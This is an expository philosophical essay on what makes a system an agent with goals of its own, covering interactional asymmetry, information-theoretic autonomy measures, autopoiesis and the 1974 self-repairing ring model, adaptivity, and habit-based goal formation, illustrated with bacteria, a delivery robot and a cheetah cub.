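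They defend the individuality condition with a regress argument. An observer can group objects however she likes, for instance by counting a table, a pen and a lamp as one "workplace" system. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer drawing it, that observer would be an agent too, and her boundary would need another observer. An agent must therefore define its own boundary. They think living things do this because their processes depend on one another and would run down in isolation. They think people call robots agents for weaker reasons, namely that the parts hold together mechanically and the whole machine does something its designer finds useful.

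"Defining Agency" rejects two simpler accounts of interactional asymmetry. One is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. A bird gliding on the wind supplies very little, but it steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding seems to be something it does. The other account is statistical, and holds that changes in the agent reliably come before changes in the environment. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically for only a split second before gravity and the air dominate both descents. A statistical measure would probably miss the difference unless someone could collect a great many nearly identical dives and falls.

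Their own proposal is that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In slightly simplified notation, the proposal is:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = M(S), during an interval T

Q is the whole set of conditions and constraints on the coupling, including those inside the agent and the environment. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both states. The asymmetry comes from p, the part of Q that the agent changes. In the equation for Δp, that change depends on the agent's own state.

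For the diver, p includes her contact with the ground, which holds her up while she stands on the cliff. Her muscle movements, which are changes in S, remove that contact, and a very different coupling then governs her descent. She has no influence over gravity, which belongs to Q but not to p. The same movements would produce only a small hop in a field, so what she does also depends on the rest of Q. The equation for Δp holds only for the interval T, because an agent doesn't have to modulate the coupling all the time. The dive can therefore be her action even though she can do almost nothing about most of it.

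The normativity condition distinguishes regulating the coupling from changing it. An agent can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, so there must be some standard that the agent's activity can meet or miss. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents. They insist that the standard come from the system's own organisation, not from an observer, and trace it to what the system needs to keep itself going. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later described agents as having a causality of their own, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws.

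Their examples show why all three conditions are needed. When a mother cat moves her kitten closer to warm it, the kitten is an individual and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother changes the coupling. Likewise, during an operation, the surgeon, rather than the patient, changes the coupling. A cell may benefit from taking in water by passive osmosis, but its organisation doesn't drive the process. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because its metabolism influences how it swims and its swimming helps to sustain its metabolism.

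### A gust, a tremor and a reach

Suppose a woman is sitting outside a café and her hand moves and touches her cup. The movement might have come from a gust of wind, a tremor, or her reaching for the cup. She is an individual in all three cases, so only the other two conditions can distinguish them.

If a gust blows her arm sideways, S changes because E acts on it. The gust also changes the contact between hand and cup, which is a condition on how they affect each other. Interactional asymmetry fails because the wind, not she, makes that change. If she tensed her shoulder against the wind, she would change p, because the stiffness of the joint affects how far a given gust moves the arm. Bracing herself could therefore be an action even if the arm still moved.

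When a tremor brings the hand of a person with Parkinson's disease into contact with a cup, the movement starts in her own nervous system and muscles. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that she is the source of the tremor, both energetically and dynamically, so interactional asymmetry holds. But the tremor lacks a norm that would make touching the cup a success or missing it a failure.

When she reaches deliberately, her muscles again change the contact between hand and cup, but now she regulates the change. If the cup is further away than she thought, she extends her arm, and if she knocks it over, the movement has failed by a standard that applied to it from the start. Davidson would also count the movement as her action, because she wanted coffee and believed there was some in the cup. Frankfurt would count it as hers because she corrects it, or is ready to.

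The theories differ on whether a robot arm acts when it reaches for a cup. The arm's movement is at least purposive by Frankfurt's definition, and the arm changes its own contact with the cup. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that the arm acts, because people decided what counts as the robot and what counts as success. They add that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the whole agent is in, works as an external constraint on that agent. The delivery robot's rule of recharging below 15 per cent seems to be such a subsystem. This view gives Frankfurt's distinction between the person and her pupil reflex a definite meaning, but it also implies that a machine may pick up cups more reliably than any person without ever acting.

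Under the normativity condition, a movement is the system's own action only if the norm it follows is also the system's own. This is a serious problem, because people often seem to act for goals that are not their own. The woman who was manipulated into her ambition still fills in the application forms herself, and nobody would compare her to the spider on strings. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a norm from outside, such as a social norm, can become an individual's own if she internalises it and her success or failure then affects her. But by that standard the woman's ambition is probably her own, although whether it was her own was the question. It seems better to treat control over the coupling and ownership of the norm separately, even if a complete agent needs both.

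Tomczyk uses the same three conditions to argue that a machine can be part of an agent when it works with people. She holds that a person together with a device, or a group of people, can meet the conditions without being alive as a whole, because the living members supply what the conditions require. A surgeon and a robotic arm might then be a single agent during an operation, though this wouldn't make the arm an agent in storage.

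It is also unclear whether existing mathematical models can represent interactional asymmetry. The free energy principle, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, describes organisms as keeping themselves in the states expected of them by minimising a quantity called free energy. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) concede that the same mathematics describes coupled pendulums, which cannot actively change their relation to each other. They hope to model agents as a narrower class of systems that choose actions according to the free energy they expect in future, and they cite a simulated bacterium that learned to find food in this way. Critics led by Miguel Aguilera argue that the principle's assumptions hold only when the interaction with the environment is symmetrical. If so, the framework leaves out the asymmetry that distinguishes the diver from the pendulum.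 Kiverstein and colleagues reply that it is too early to conclude this, but acknowledge that some of the models they need don't yet exist.

### Measuring self-determination

Another approach is to record a system and its environment and calculate how far the system determines its own states. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, offered a tentative measure of this kind. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

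H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone tosses it and 0 bits once we know how it landed. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, when we know Y.

Let Sₜ be the system's state at time t and let E₍past₎ be the environment's history up to that time. The measure of autonomy is

A = H(Sₜ | E₍past₎) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, E₍past₎).

The measure starts with how uncertain the system's next state is when we know only the environment's past. This uncertainty shows how far the environment leaves that state undetermined. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls it non-heteronomy, where heteronomy means being governed by something other than oneself. But a system could also be hard to predict because it is random, so the measure subtracts the uncertainty that remains when we also know the system's previous state. The difference measures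 how much the system's own past determines its next state beyond what the environment's past determines.

Suppose a unit has two states, 0 and 1, and its environment supplies a random 0 or 1 at each step. If the unit copies its last input, the environment completely determines its state, so both entropies are 0 and A = 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the unit's state is instead set by a fair coin flip at each step, nothing in the environment's past or the unit's own past helps predict it, so both entropies are 1 bit and A = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

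Now suppose the unit holds a stored bit. Somebody sets it to 0 or 1 at random before the run starts, and it stays the same from then on. Over many such runs, the environment's past says nothing about the bit, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The unit's previous state removes all of it, so A = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a unit with two states can score. (It matters that there are many runs. In a single run the bit never varies, so there would be no uncertainty to begin with.)

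The score becomes ambiguous when the system affects its environment. Suppose the stored bit controls a lamp, which is on when the bit is 1. Anyone who has watched the lamp knows the bit, so both entropies and A fall to 0, although nothing inside the unit has changed. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and using H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁), which brings the score back to 1 bit. But suppose somebody sets the lamp at random and the unit copies it. The lamp and the bit still always agree, so the records and scores are the same as before, even though the lamp now controls the unit. For cases in which we know how the parts interact, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of the measure, which in effect checks whether the lamp changes when we flip the bit.

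Knowing the wiring doesn't help attribute the next state when the system and the environment determine it jointly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) uses the logical function XOR as the standard example. Suppose a unit changes its state when the input is 1 and keeps it when the input is 0. With random inputs, neither the unit's previous state nor the input alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it completely. A is 1 bit, so the formula attributes the next state entirely to the system, even though the environment contributed equally.

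All these calculations also assume that we know where the system ends and the environment begins. Bertschinger and colleagues came to doubt that this assumption was harmless. Their test cases included gliders in the Game of Life, patterns that travel across a grid while the cells that make them up keep changing. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) goes further, arguing that correlations over time cannot separate the system's contribution from the environment's, which makes the boundary difficult to infer. The measure can't replace the individuality condition, because someone must draw the boundary before calculating anything.

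Anil Seth's measure, which he set out in *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality* (2010), is based on a similar idea but uses regression. In economics, one series of data "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other. Seth turned this round and considered how much a system's own past improves predictions of its future, once the past of its environment is already in the model. Let V₀ be the variance of the prediction errors without the system's own past and V₁ the variance with it. The system's autonomy is then

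G = ln(V₀ / V₁).

The copying unit and the coin-flipping unit also score 0 on this measure, since adding their own past doesn't improve the predictions. If a system with memory keeps a fraction a of its previous value at each step and adds fresh noise, whatever the environment does, then V₀/V₁ = 1/(1 − a²). G is 0 when a = 0, because the system then has no memory. It is about 1.66 when a = 0.9 and grows without limit as a approaches 1.

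If the errors are normally distributed and both measures use the same histories, the difference of entropies is exactly half of Seth's figure (in natural units, not bits). This is because the entropy of a normally distributed error is ½ ln(2πeV), which makes the difference ½ ln(V₀/V₁). This relation does not hold when the variables are related nonlinearly. For example, linear regression finds no pattern in the XOR unit, so G is 0 where A is 1 bit. However, regression works directly on continuous recordings, whereas the entropies require enough data to estimate whole probability distributions.

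### Control without a goal

The stored bit gets the highest score a two-state unit can, but it has no goal. It doesn't seek or correct for anything, and no outcome would count as its failure. No one would call its staying the same an action, either. The score reflects memory, as Nils Bertschinger noted in a 2009 research summary that reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

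The same thing happens in artificial agents that do have a task. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, studied simulated agents with evolved networks of at most four hidden units. The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns, and evolution favoured those that visited more of the path. In the easiest version, the symbols always had the same meaning. In a harder version, the experimenter reassigned the meanings at random for each trial, so agents did better if they worked out the meanings and remembered them. Albantakis then compared the agents that had learned to complete every path, all 50 in the easy version and 31 of 50 in the harder one.

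A version of Bertschinger's measure that used four steps of sensor history in place of the environment's past was near 0 for the easy task and about 1 bit for the harder one. Albantakis suggests that this bit was the agent's memory of which symbol meant right. If so, the agent had stored a fact about the environment. The networks were deterministic, so if each began every trial in the same state, a sensor record going back to the start of the trial would have accounted for the bit and reduced the score to 0. How autonomous the agents appear therefore depends partly on how far back the record goes.

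The scores hardly varied among agents doing the same task, even though their networks differed considerably. A separate calculation measured how much the hidden units contributed to the direct causes of each movement. Its results varied a great deal and did not correlate with the other autonomy measures. Even in a network this small, determining its own internal states is apparently different from being the source of its movements. The experimenter chose the task throughout.

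A low score doesn't rule out action either. Suppose a volunteer in a reaction-time experiment presses a button when, and only when, a lamp comes on. If the record covers only the lamp and the button, her presses match the lamp exactly and score 0 bits. But each press is plainly her action, because she has a reason for it, guides her finger, and could stop.

We therefore can't infer anything about goals from these measures. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) comes close to doing so. Citing Bertschinger and Seth among others, it defines autonomy as the degree to which the environment doesn't determine a system's behaviour "and, thus, the degree to which a system determines its own goals". The stored bit shows that the second part of this definition doesn't follow from the first. The inference fails even if we apply it only to systems that already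 have goals. Suppose the factory picks one of eight wards at random and writes it into a delivery robot's memory as its permanent destination. Over many such robots, nothing in the hospital's history predicts the stored destination and the robot's own previous state predicts it perfectly, so this part of its memory scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot that had chosen the ward itself and remembered the choice could have the same score.

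## Goals that come from keeping oneself in existence

A delivery robot with a destination ward stored in its memory continues to exist even if it never finds the ward, but a bacterium that never finds food dies. Several theories of life base goal ownership on this difference. On these theories, a system has goals of its own when its activity makes and maintains the system itself. Its existence then depends on how that activity goes, which provides a standard of success that nobody outside the system had to set. Finding food therefore counts as the bacterium's own goal, because the bacterium needs food to stay alive.

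The idea may also end the regress about installed motives. The robot's power motive seemed to be the hospital's as much as the robot's, and adding an earlier motive to explain it didn't help. A system that makes itself doesn't need an earlier motive to give it a stake in getting energy. It has that stake as long as it keeps making itself, no matter who or what first built it.

### Self-production

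In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

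The standard example is a living cell. Its reactions produce the enzymes that drive those reactions and the membrane that holds the cell together. In the biochemist Hofmeyr's more detailed account, enzymes drive the cell's chemistry, and the fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which new proteins fold into working enzymes and transporters. The transporters in the membrane keep the salts in the fluid at the right levels. If any of the three failed, the other two would eventually fail as well.

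Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientific accounts of life usually list either its ingredients or its typical features, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. Varela and colleagues instead sought to define life by its organisation, meaning the relations between components that make a system the kind of unit it is. A cell can replace all its molecules and keep its organisation. Their definition leaves out reproduction because a unit must exist before it can reproduce, so a sterile mule is as alive as a horse.

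Varela and colleagues call a system allopoietic if its operation produces something other than itself. Their example is the ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins. A ribosome consists partly of proteins that ribosomes built, but its own operation doesn't assemble it. They conclude that allopoietic systems are "by constitution non-autonomous". The delivery robot is allopoietic, since it moves boxes and makes no part of itself.

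### A membrane that repairs itself

The 1974 paper also describes a computer model meant to show the organisation at work in something simpler than any known cell. The model runs on a grid that contains many substrate particles, one or more catalysts, links that form from substrate, and some empty squares.

At each time step, the particles move at random. Substrate can only drift into empty squares, while links and catalysts are heavier and push the substrate aside. When two neighbouring substrate particles are next to a catalyst, they can combine into one link, which leaves an empty square behind. A catalyst can produce at most one link per step. Links that meet can bond into chains, and bonded links stop moving. Every link, bonded or not, has the same small probability, p, of disintegrating at each step.

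Sometimes a chain of links closes into a ring with a catalyst inside. Substrate can pass through the ring's wall, which is one link thick, but catalysts and loose links cannot. Substrate therefore keeps entering, and the catalyst turns it into new links. When a link in the wall disintegrates, a loose link may drift into the gap and bond there before the catalyst escapes. The wall thus holds in the catalyst and loose links that keep it in repair.

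A ring in this model is unlikely to last long without repair. Varela and colleagues report that no lasting structure formed unless p, the probability that a link decays in one step, was below about 0.01, and that a ring needs at least ten or so links to enclose any space. With p = 0.01, a ring of ten links gets through one step intact with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Without repair, its chance of remaining intact for 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A ring of 30 links loses links three times as fast, but a single catalyst makes no more of them than before, and each replacement still has to reach the gap by chance, so decay limits how large a ring can grow.

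Nothing in the ring produces the catalyst, which makes it an awkward part of the model. Varela and colleagues allow for this in their six-step test for whether a system is autopoietic. The early steps require an identifiable boundary and components whose properties explain how they interact. The boundary must then hold together through interactions between its own parts, and the system must produce those parts. It must also produce all its other components, except for permanent ones needed to make the rest. The catalyst qualifies as an exception, but this is a concession, because the ring depends on a part it could never replace. The delivery robot has a boundary and suitable components, but it fails the requirement to produce the parts of its boundary, because a factory moulded its casing panels.

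### A rule the paper left out

The published rules were not enough to produce this behaviour. McMullin (1997) reviewed the original algorithm in *Computational Autopoiesis* from the point of view of someone trying to rebuild it. McMullin and Varela (1997) then reported that their new version needed another interaction, "chain-based bond inhibition", which the 1974 paper hadn't documented. They rediscovered it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the model.

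The problem occurs inside the ring, where the catalyst keeps making links. Under the published rules, any two free links that meet can bond. Since bonded links can't move, the interior fills up with short chains, and few links remain free to reach a gap. The missing rule prevents free links from bonding when they are close to an intact chain. In a small ring, nearly every position is close to the chain, so the links stay free until there is a gap to repair.

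McMullin and Varela took the episode as an argument for publishing complete software along with results. Varela and colleagues had insisted that no single property of the components determines whether an autopoietic system results, because every property that plays a part is necessary. The missing rule supports this claim, since self-repair depended on one small local interaction. But it also shows how carefully the programmers had to adjust the artificial chemistry, which makes it less obvious how much of the ring's persistence is due to the ring itself.

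### Organisational closure and two kinds of purpose

Autopoiesis is too narrow to define autonomy in general if some autonomous systems, such as social ones, don't manufacture their own material parts. Varela therefore separated the two ideas in 1979. He proposed that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another in a network and together make the system a recognisable unit. Froese and colleagues describe this as essentially the definition of autopoiesis without requiring physical synthesis and destruction. Later writers often use the term "operational closure", but Vernon and colleagues reserve "organisational closure" for systems that also produce or construct themselves. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, place autopoiesis within a wider tradition of theories of biological autonomy, which explain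 living things by their organisation as well as their components.

A cell has closure even though it must constantly take in matter and energy. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, explain closure in terms of constraints, the structures that channel this flow as a pipe channels water. A cell's membrane and enzymes are constraints. A system is closed when its constraints depend on one another to be maintained.

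Gambarotto and Mossio use self-maintenance to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic purposes. In both cases, something exists partly because of its effects. Hospitals keep delivery robots because the robots deliver things. But the robot's purpose is extrinsic, because this explanation depends on the hospital's staff, who buy and repair robots for purposes of their own. A bacterium's purpose is intrinsic, because its activity maintains it without depending on anyone else's purposes.

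Critics object that this view gives purposes to too many things. In the water cycle, evaporation leads to rain and rain to further evaporation, yet nobody thinks the cycle has a goal. Gambarotto and Mossio reply that outside conditions fully determine the water cycle. A cell, by contrast, would not exist unless its own constraints acted on the flow of energy.

A candle flame is a harder case, because it melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it burns. Barandiaran and Moreno suggested in 2006 that a self-organising system must generate at least one constraint, while an autonomous system must generate an increasing number. By this standard the flame is less autonomous than a cell, but the difference is apparently only one of degree.

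Scientists also distrust the idea of purposes in nature because it seems to make the future cause the past, attribute intentions to things without minds, or require a mysterious force. Gambarotto and Mossio argue that intrinsic purposes do none of these things. Each cause in the circle comes before its effect. Food that a cell absorbs now maintains the enzymes that will digest its next meal, and ordinary chemistry explains every step.

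### What each kind of autonomy leaves out

A robot can navigate a crowded corridor better than a bacterium could, but it does not produce itself as a bacterium does. To describe such cases, Froese and colleagues distinguished behavioural autonomy, which the robot has, from constitutive autonomy, which it lacks, and they found a weakness in each concept.

The behavioural approach covers both animals and machines, but using it to specify what makes them autonomous is difficult. Many systems pass its tests trivially, and Froese and colleagues feared that this would make the word "autonomous" meaningless. The constitutive approach offers a more precise definition, but few things other than organisms satisfy it. It excludes all the robots that existed when they wrote and most, if not all, other artificial agents, so it prevents most research in artificial life from helping to explain autonomy.

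Froese and colleagues propose treating behavioural and constitutive autonomy as separate dimensions, so a better robot can score higher on the first while its constitutive autonomy stays at zero. It is less clear whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela thought nothing could be partly autopoietic. The philosopher Mark Bickhard held that a system is autonomous if it actively contributes to its own persistence, which it can do in different ways and to different degrees. Froese and colleagues also consider a scale that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady) to autopoiesis, where the system keeps its own organisation steady. They admit that the terms need better definitions. Including negative feedback is especially doubtful, because a thermostat's feedback controls the temperature of the room but does not maintain the thermostat.

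Varela's all-or-nothing view has difficulties too. The 1974 paper points out that stopping every process in the model while the catalyst is inside the ring produces a crystal, not an autopoietic system. A frozen embryo is in nearly the same condition, yet it may develop normally once thawed. On Varela's view, it would presumably stop being autopoietic when frozen and become autopoietic again when thawed.

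Researchers often leave out the constitutive side, meaning the processes by which an agent keeps itself in existence. Beer assumes that a simulated agent is alive, sets limits that its state must not cross, and studies only its behaviour. Froese and colleagues remark that such an agent is constitutively autonomous "by definition only". If a simulated creature dies when its energy variable reaches zero, it dies because a programmer wrote that rule, not because reaching zero damages anything. Beer himself called the separation between behaviour and viability somewhat artificial.

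### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

These agents lack precariousness. Vernon and colleagues describe living systems as delicate, because stronger forces around them can easily disrupt them, and as dissipative, because they run down without a supply of energy or matter. They have to keep working to remain what they are. If the delivery robot's battery runs flat, the robot sits undamaged until somebody charges it. An active cell that runs out of energy can't maintain its membrane or replace its enzymes, so it soon breaks down and new energy can't restore it.

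A precarious cell has something to lose, but self-production alone doesn't make one survivable condition better for the cell than another. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) addresses this problem by adding a requirement, adaptivity. The bacterium *E. coli* illustrates why adaptivity is needed.

*E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tends to delay the next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds while runs away from it last 1 second. It then covers 30 micrometres on a run towards the sugar and 20 on a run away, so each such pair of runs brings it 10 micrometres closer, even though the direction of each run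 is random.

A bacterium produces itself, and is therefore autopoietic, both where sugar is plentiful and where there is only just enough. Since autopoiesis is all or nothing, the theory provides no basis for ranking the two places. Under the theory, death counts as a failure, but swimming the wrong way doesn't count as one until the bacterium is dead.

Di Paolo's solution requires the system to respond to the direction of change in its condition. Let d be the distance between its present state and the nearest state in which self-production would break down. Bare autopoiesis requires only that d > 0. An adaptive system must also, at least when d is small, distinguish changes that reduce d from changes that increase it, and act to slow or reverse those that reduce it. By this standard, a hungry bacterium swimming away from sugar is doing badly even though it is still alive, and it succeeds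 by turning back. Sugar is food only in relation to this activity.

The ring in the 1974 model is not adaptive in this sense. It can mend a gap, but nothing in it detects one, and the catalyst follows the same rule whether the wall is whole or broken. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the system's dynamics. This is plausible, because a part that only rose and fell with the metabolism couldn't do much to correct it. In the bacterium, the proteins that sense sugar and control the tumbling play roughly this role.

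Decoupling also creates a problem for ownership. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some substances it can hardly metabolise. Its sensing system evidently responds to certain molecules whether or not they feed the cell. The system is therefore rather like the delivery robot's recharging rule, which looked like an external constraint for the same reason.

A defender can answer that a bacterium without food would soon be unable to power its swimming or replace its sensing proteins, while the robot's rule would survive unchanged on its chip. This seems right, but it relies on organisational closure, not adaptivity. Adaptivity explains how one living condition can be better than another, but closure is still needed to explain why the standard belongs to the bacterium.

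### From staying in existence to what is good for the system

The fact that sugar keeps the bacterium going does not by itself show that sugar is good for it. Dry wood keeps a forest fire going, and nobody concludes that it is good for the fire. Adaptivity distinguishes the two cases, since a fire does nothing to keep itself going when the wood is running out. But this only tells us which systems the theory credits with a good of their own. A critic can still ask why regulating one's own persistence should produce anything more than further persistence.

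The best reply is that we can't replace the bacterium's basic standard the way we can a thermostat's. A householder can turn the thermostat from 20 degrees to 15, and it will work just as well by the new standard. But a bacterium whose activity stopped maintaining it would soon cease to exist. Its organisation therefore makes continued existence the standard for its activity, without any observer having to choose it. This is a good argument that the standard is the bacterium's own, but a much weaker argument that anything matters to the bacterium, at least if mattering involves feeling or caring.

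Even the standard is less definite than it appears. Barrett notes that the original framework was purely proscriptive, meaning it ruled out whatever would destroy the system and permitted everything else. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela gave purpose a central place in the theory, which Barrett thinks made the nature of value ambiguous. Barrett accepts that adaptivity and agency were important additions but thinks they left the ambiguity unresolved.

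Suppose a bacterium already has all the sugar it can use but keeps swimming towards more. It is in no danger, so a proscriptive standard gives it no reason to prefer one direction to another. Di Paolo's condition doesn't help either, because it applies when the system is close to breakdown. The bacterium would have a reason to seek more sugar if a larger margin of safety were always better, but that is a new claim about what is good for the bacterium, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the bacterium maintains itself.

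### Goals that put the agent at risk

A goal can clearly be a person's own even if pursuing it may kill her, as when a woman goes on hunger strike for a political cause. If a goal belonged to an agent only when it helped keep the agent in existence, her desire to eat would be her own but her protest would not, and most people would say the reverse. Many animals also do things that shorten their lives. Pacific salmon, for example, die after swimming upriver to spawn.

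Some theorists of biological autonomy deal with reproduction by counting parent and offspring as parts of one longer-lasting organisation, the lineage. The salmon's journey then helps to maintain the lineage, but the goal seems to belong to the lineage rather than to the salmon. By the same reasoning, the hunger striker's protest would be a goal of her movement rather than her own, even if she were its only remaining member.

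Another reply drops the requirement that every goal serve survival. According to Gambarotto and Mossio, some enactive theories hold that there is "continuity without identity" between life and mind, meaning that the mind is founded on biological agency but isn't reducible to it. Self-maintenance would then make it possible for an organism to have goals at all, but some of its later goals could have no bearing on its survival or even threaten it. Some enactive theorists add that habits can have their own norms, which don't depend on metabolism.

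This reply is more convincing, but it reduces what the theory can explain. The woman whose ambition somebody planted by manipulation has a body that maintains itself just as the hunger striker's does. If self-maintenance is only a precondition for having goals, it can't explain why the protest is the hunger striker's own while the ambition may not be the other woman's. It might still explain why both women differ from the delivery robot.

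### Can a simulation be autopoietic?

Varela and colleagues thought that the ring in their model really was autopoietic. They argued that any space could replace physical space, and that any entities with suitable properties could replace molecules. Froese and colleagues list several researchers who later denied that computational entities could be autopoietic even in principle. Varela himself was one of them, in a 1997 paper, though that same year he and McMullin described their new computer model as exhibiting "autopoietic organization".

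The two positions may be compatible. Battle writes that an autopoietic system is alive if it produces itself in physical space. A ring on a grid could then have the organisation of a living thing without being alive.

Thompson (1997) argues against the thesis that life could exist in a purely computational medium. The relation between DNA triplets and the amino acids they specify looks like a code, but he argues that its symbolic properties are high-level features of physical interactions that are not themselves symbolic. If that is right, the symbols in a cell depend on its physical dynamics, and copying the symbols without the dynamics would leave out what they depend on. The Observer, a newsletter that carried debates about autopoiesis, printed a similar remark in its *Notes from the Editor*, that virtual life "can no more BE alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot".

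A simulated fire isn't hot, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the comparison with fire doesn't settle the dispute. The dispute depends on whether autopoiesis is more like heat or more like addition. The 1974 definition treats it as a pattern of relations between processes, which is closer to addition. On Gambarotto and Mossio's account, an autonomous system must use a flow of energy to maintain the structures that channel that flow, which is closer to heat. The ring uses no energy to hold itself together, because the computer's memory preserves each link until a rule removes it.

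The ring had no say in its rate of decay, p, which the programmers chose. A cell likewise had no say in the physical laws that fix how quickly its parts decay. If the programmers set p to zero, the ring would last forever without repairing anything, but a theory on which a system's origin doesn't matter can hardly treat their choice of p as a reason to think the ring's precariousness isn't real. The argument from energy is a better reason to deny that the ring maintains itself in the way a cell does.

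Much of the research can go on without settling whether a model of autopoiesis is itself autopoietic. Beer (2004), in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, examined a glider from the Game of Life to clarify the theory's concepts. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* extends this work to how gliders arise, multiply and die out, and describes the Game of Life as a "toy model". López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, present a mathematical model that they say captures autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation, which a model can do without having any of the three itself.

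Chemists have avoided the dispute. The 1974 paper suggested making a liposome, a tiny bubble of fatty molecules, whose contents would produce the molecules of its own wall. Nobody had tried this at the time, but since the early 1990s researchers in chemical autopoiesis have worked on laboratory models of cellular life. A bubble that kept replacing its own wall would be an artefact that produces itself in physical space, so being artificial does not in itself rule out self-production.

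The disagreement about the ring makes little difference for most existing software. The delivery robot's control program doesn't simulate a system that makes its own parts. It doesn't produce the instructions it runs on, and those instructions remain intact when it stops running. Such a program would not be autopoietic even if a system could be autopoietic in any space.

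## Goals formed through habit and interaction

Cases like the hunger strike call for a theory that doesn't require every goal to serve survival. Cognitive constructivists still link goals to self-maintenance, but they allow an agent to form goals that don't come from its metabolism. They hold that an animal constructs such goals by acting, observing the results, and adjusting its aims. Some also argue that a network of habits can maintain itself much as a cell does, and that many goals belong to this network.

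### From a flame to a bacterium

Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, begins by distinguishing two kinds of stability. An atom lasts unless something hits it hard enough to break it up, and it would last just as well in complete isolation. A candle flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen keep arriving, so isolating it puts it out. Bickhard bases function on this difference. Whatever contributes to maintaining the conditions for burning serves a function relative to the flame.

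The flame makes some of these contributions itself, by melting its wax and drawing in air, and Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining. But the flame can't switch to another way of burning when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling as the sugar concentration changes. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own capacity to maintain itself.

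More complex agents need some indication of which actions their situation allows. Bickhard's example is that nobody can open the fridge for a beer in the middle of a forest. These indications can be false, which gives the agent something to learn from. A flame can go out, but it can't be wrong in this way because it has no indication of what would happen if it burned differently.

The bacterium switches between two activities by a rule that its experience does little to change. It has not formed a goal, because a system can form one only if it can alter the standards by which it switches.

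### How a cheetah acquires a goal

Christensen and Hooker (2000), in *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, call their approach "interactivist-constructivist". It begins with directed processes, which channel energy and materials into rebuilding the system they belong to. Hooker, in *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, describes two such cycles in every living thing. One repairs the body, and the other finds what the repairs require. The organism has to coordinate the two cycles so that supplies arrive when and where it can use them.

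Christensen and Hooker trace norms to closure, which a cycle achieves when it restores the conditions it needs to start again. A single cell's only measure of success is whether it stays alive. Larger animals have signals that stand in for survival. Hunger starts a search for food when blood sugar falls below the level the body needs, and satiation ends the search when the level returns to normal.

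An agent is self-directed if it can anticipate how an interaction will go, evaluate the result using signals such as hunger, and use both to modify what it does. According to Hooker, mosquitoes are not self-directed, because they find blood by responding to local chemical gradients and can't improve their method. A bumblebee is self-directed in a simple way. It learns which flowers currently give the most nectar, but it can't learn to predict the flowering season or change its standard for a good flower. In Hooker's example, a cheetah cub can make changes of this sort to its hunting.

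Suppose a hungry cub charges at a gazelle from 80 metres away. The cub anticipates that running at the gazelle will end in food, though it needn't picture anything. If the cub can sprint at 25 metres a second for 12 seconds and the gazelle runs at 20, the cub gains 60 metres and is still 20 metres short when it has to stop. It remains hungry, which marks the hunt as a failure. Next time it creeps to within 50 metres before charging, and it succeeds. After enough hunts it has acquired what Hooker calls a nearness norm. It now aims to get close before breaking cover, and it can succeed or fail at that before it knows whether it will eat.

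The new norm also helps the cub learn. From its first failures, the cub could learn only that something had gone wrong. Now, if a charge from 50 metres fails, distance probably wasn't the problem, so the cub may have erred by choosing a healthy adult over a young or weak animal. Christensen and Hooker call this self-directed anticipative learning, in which an agent gets better at finding its errors as it gets better at the task.

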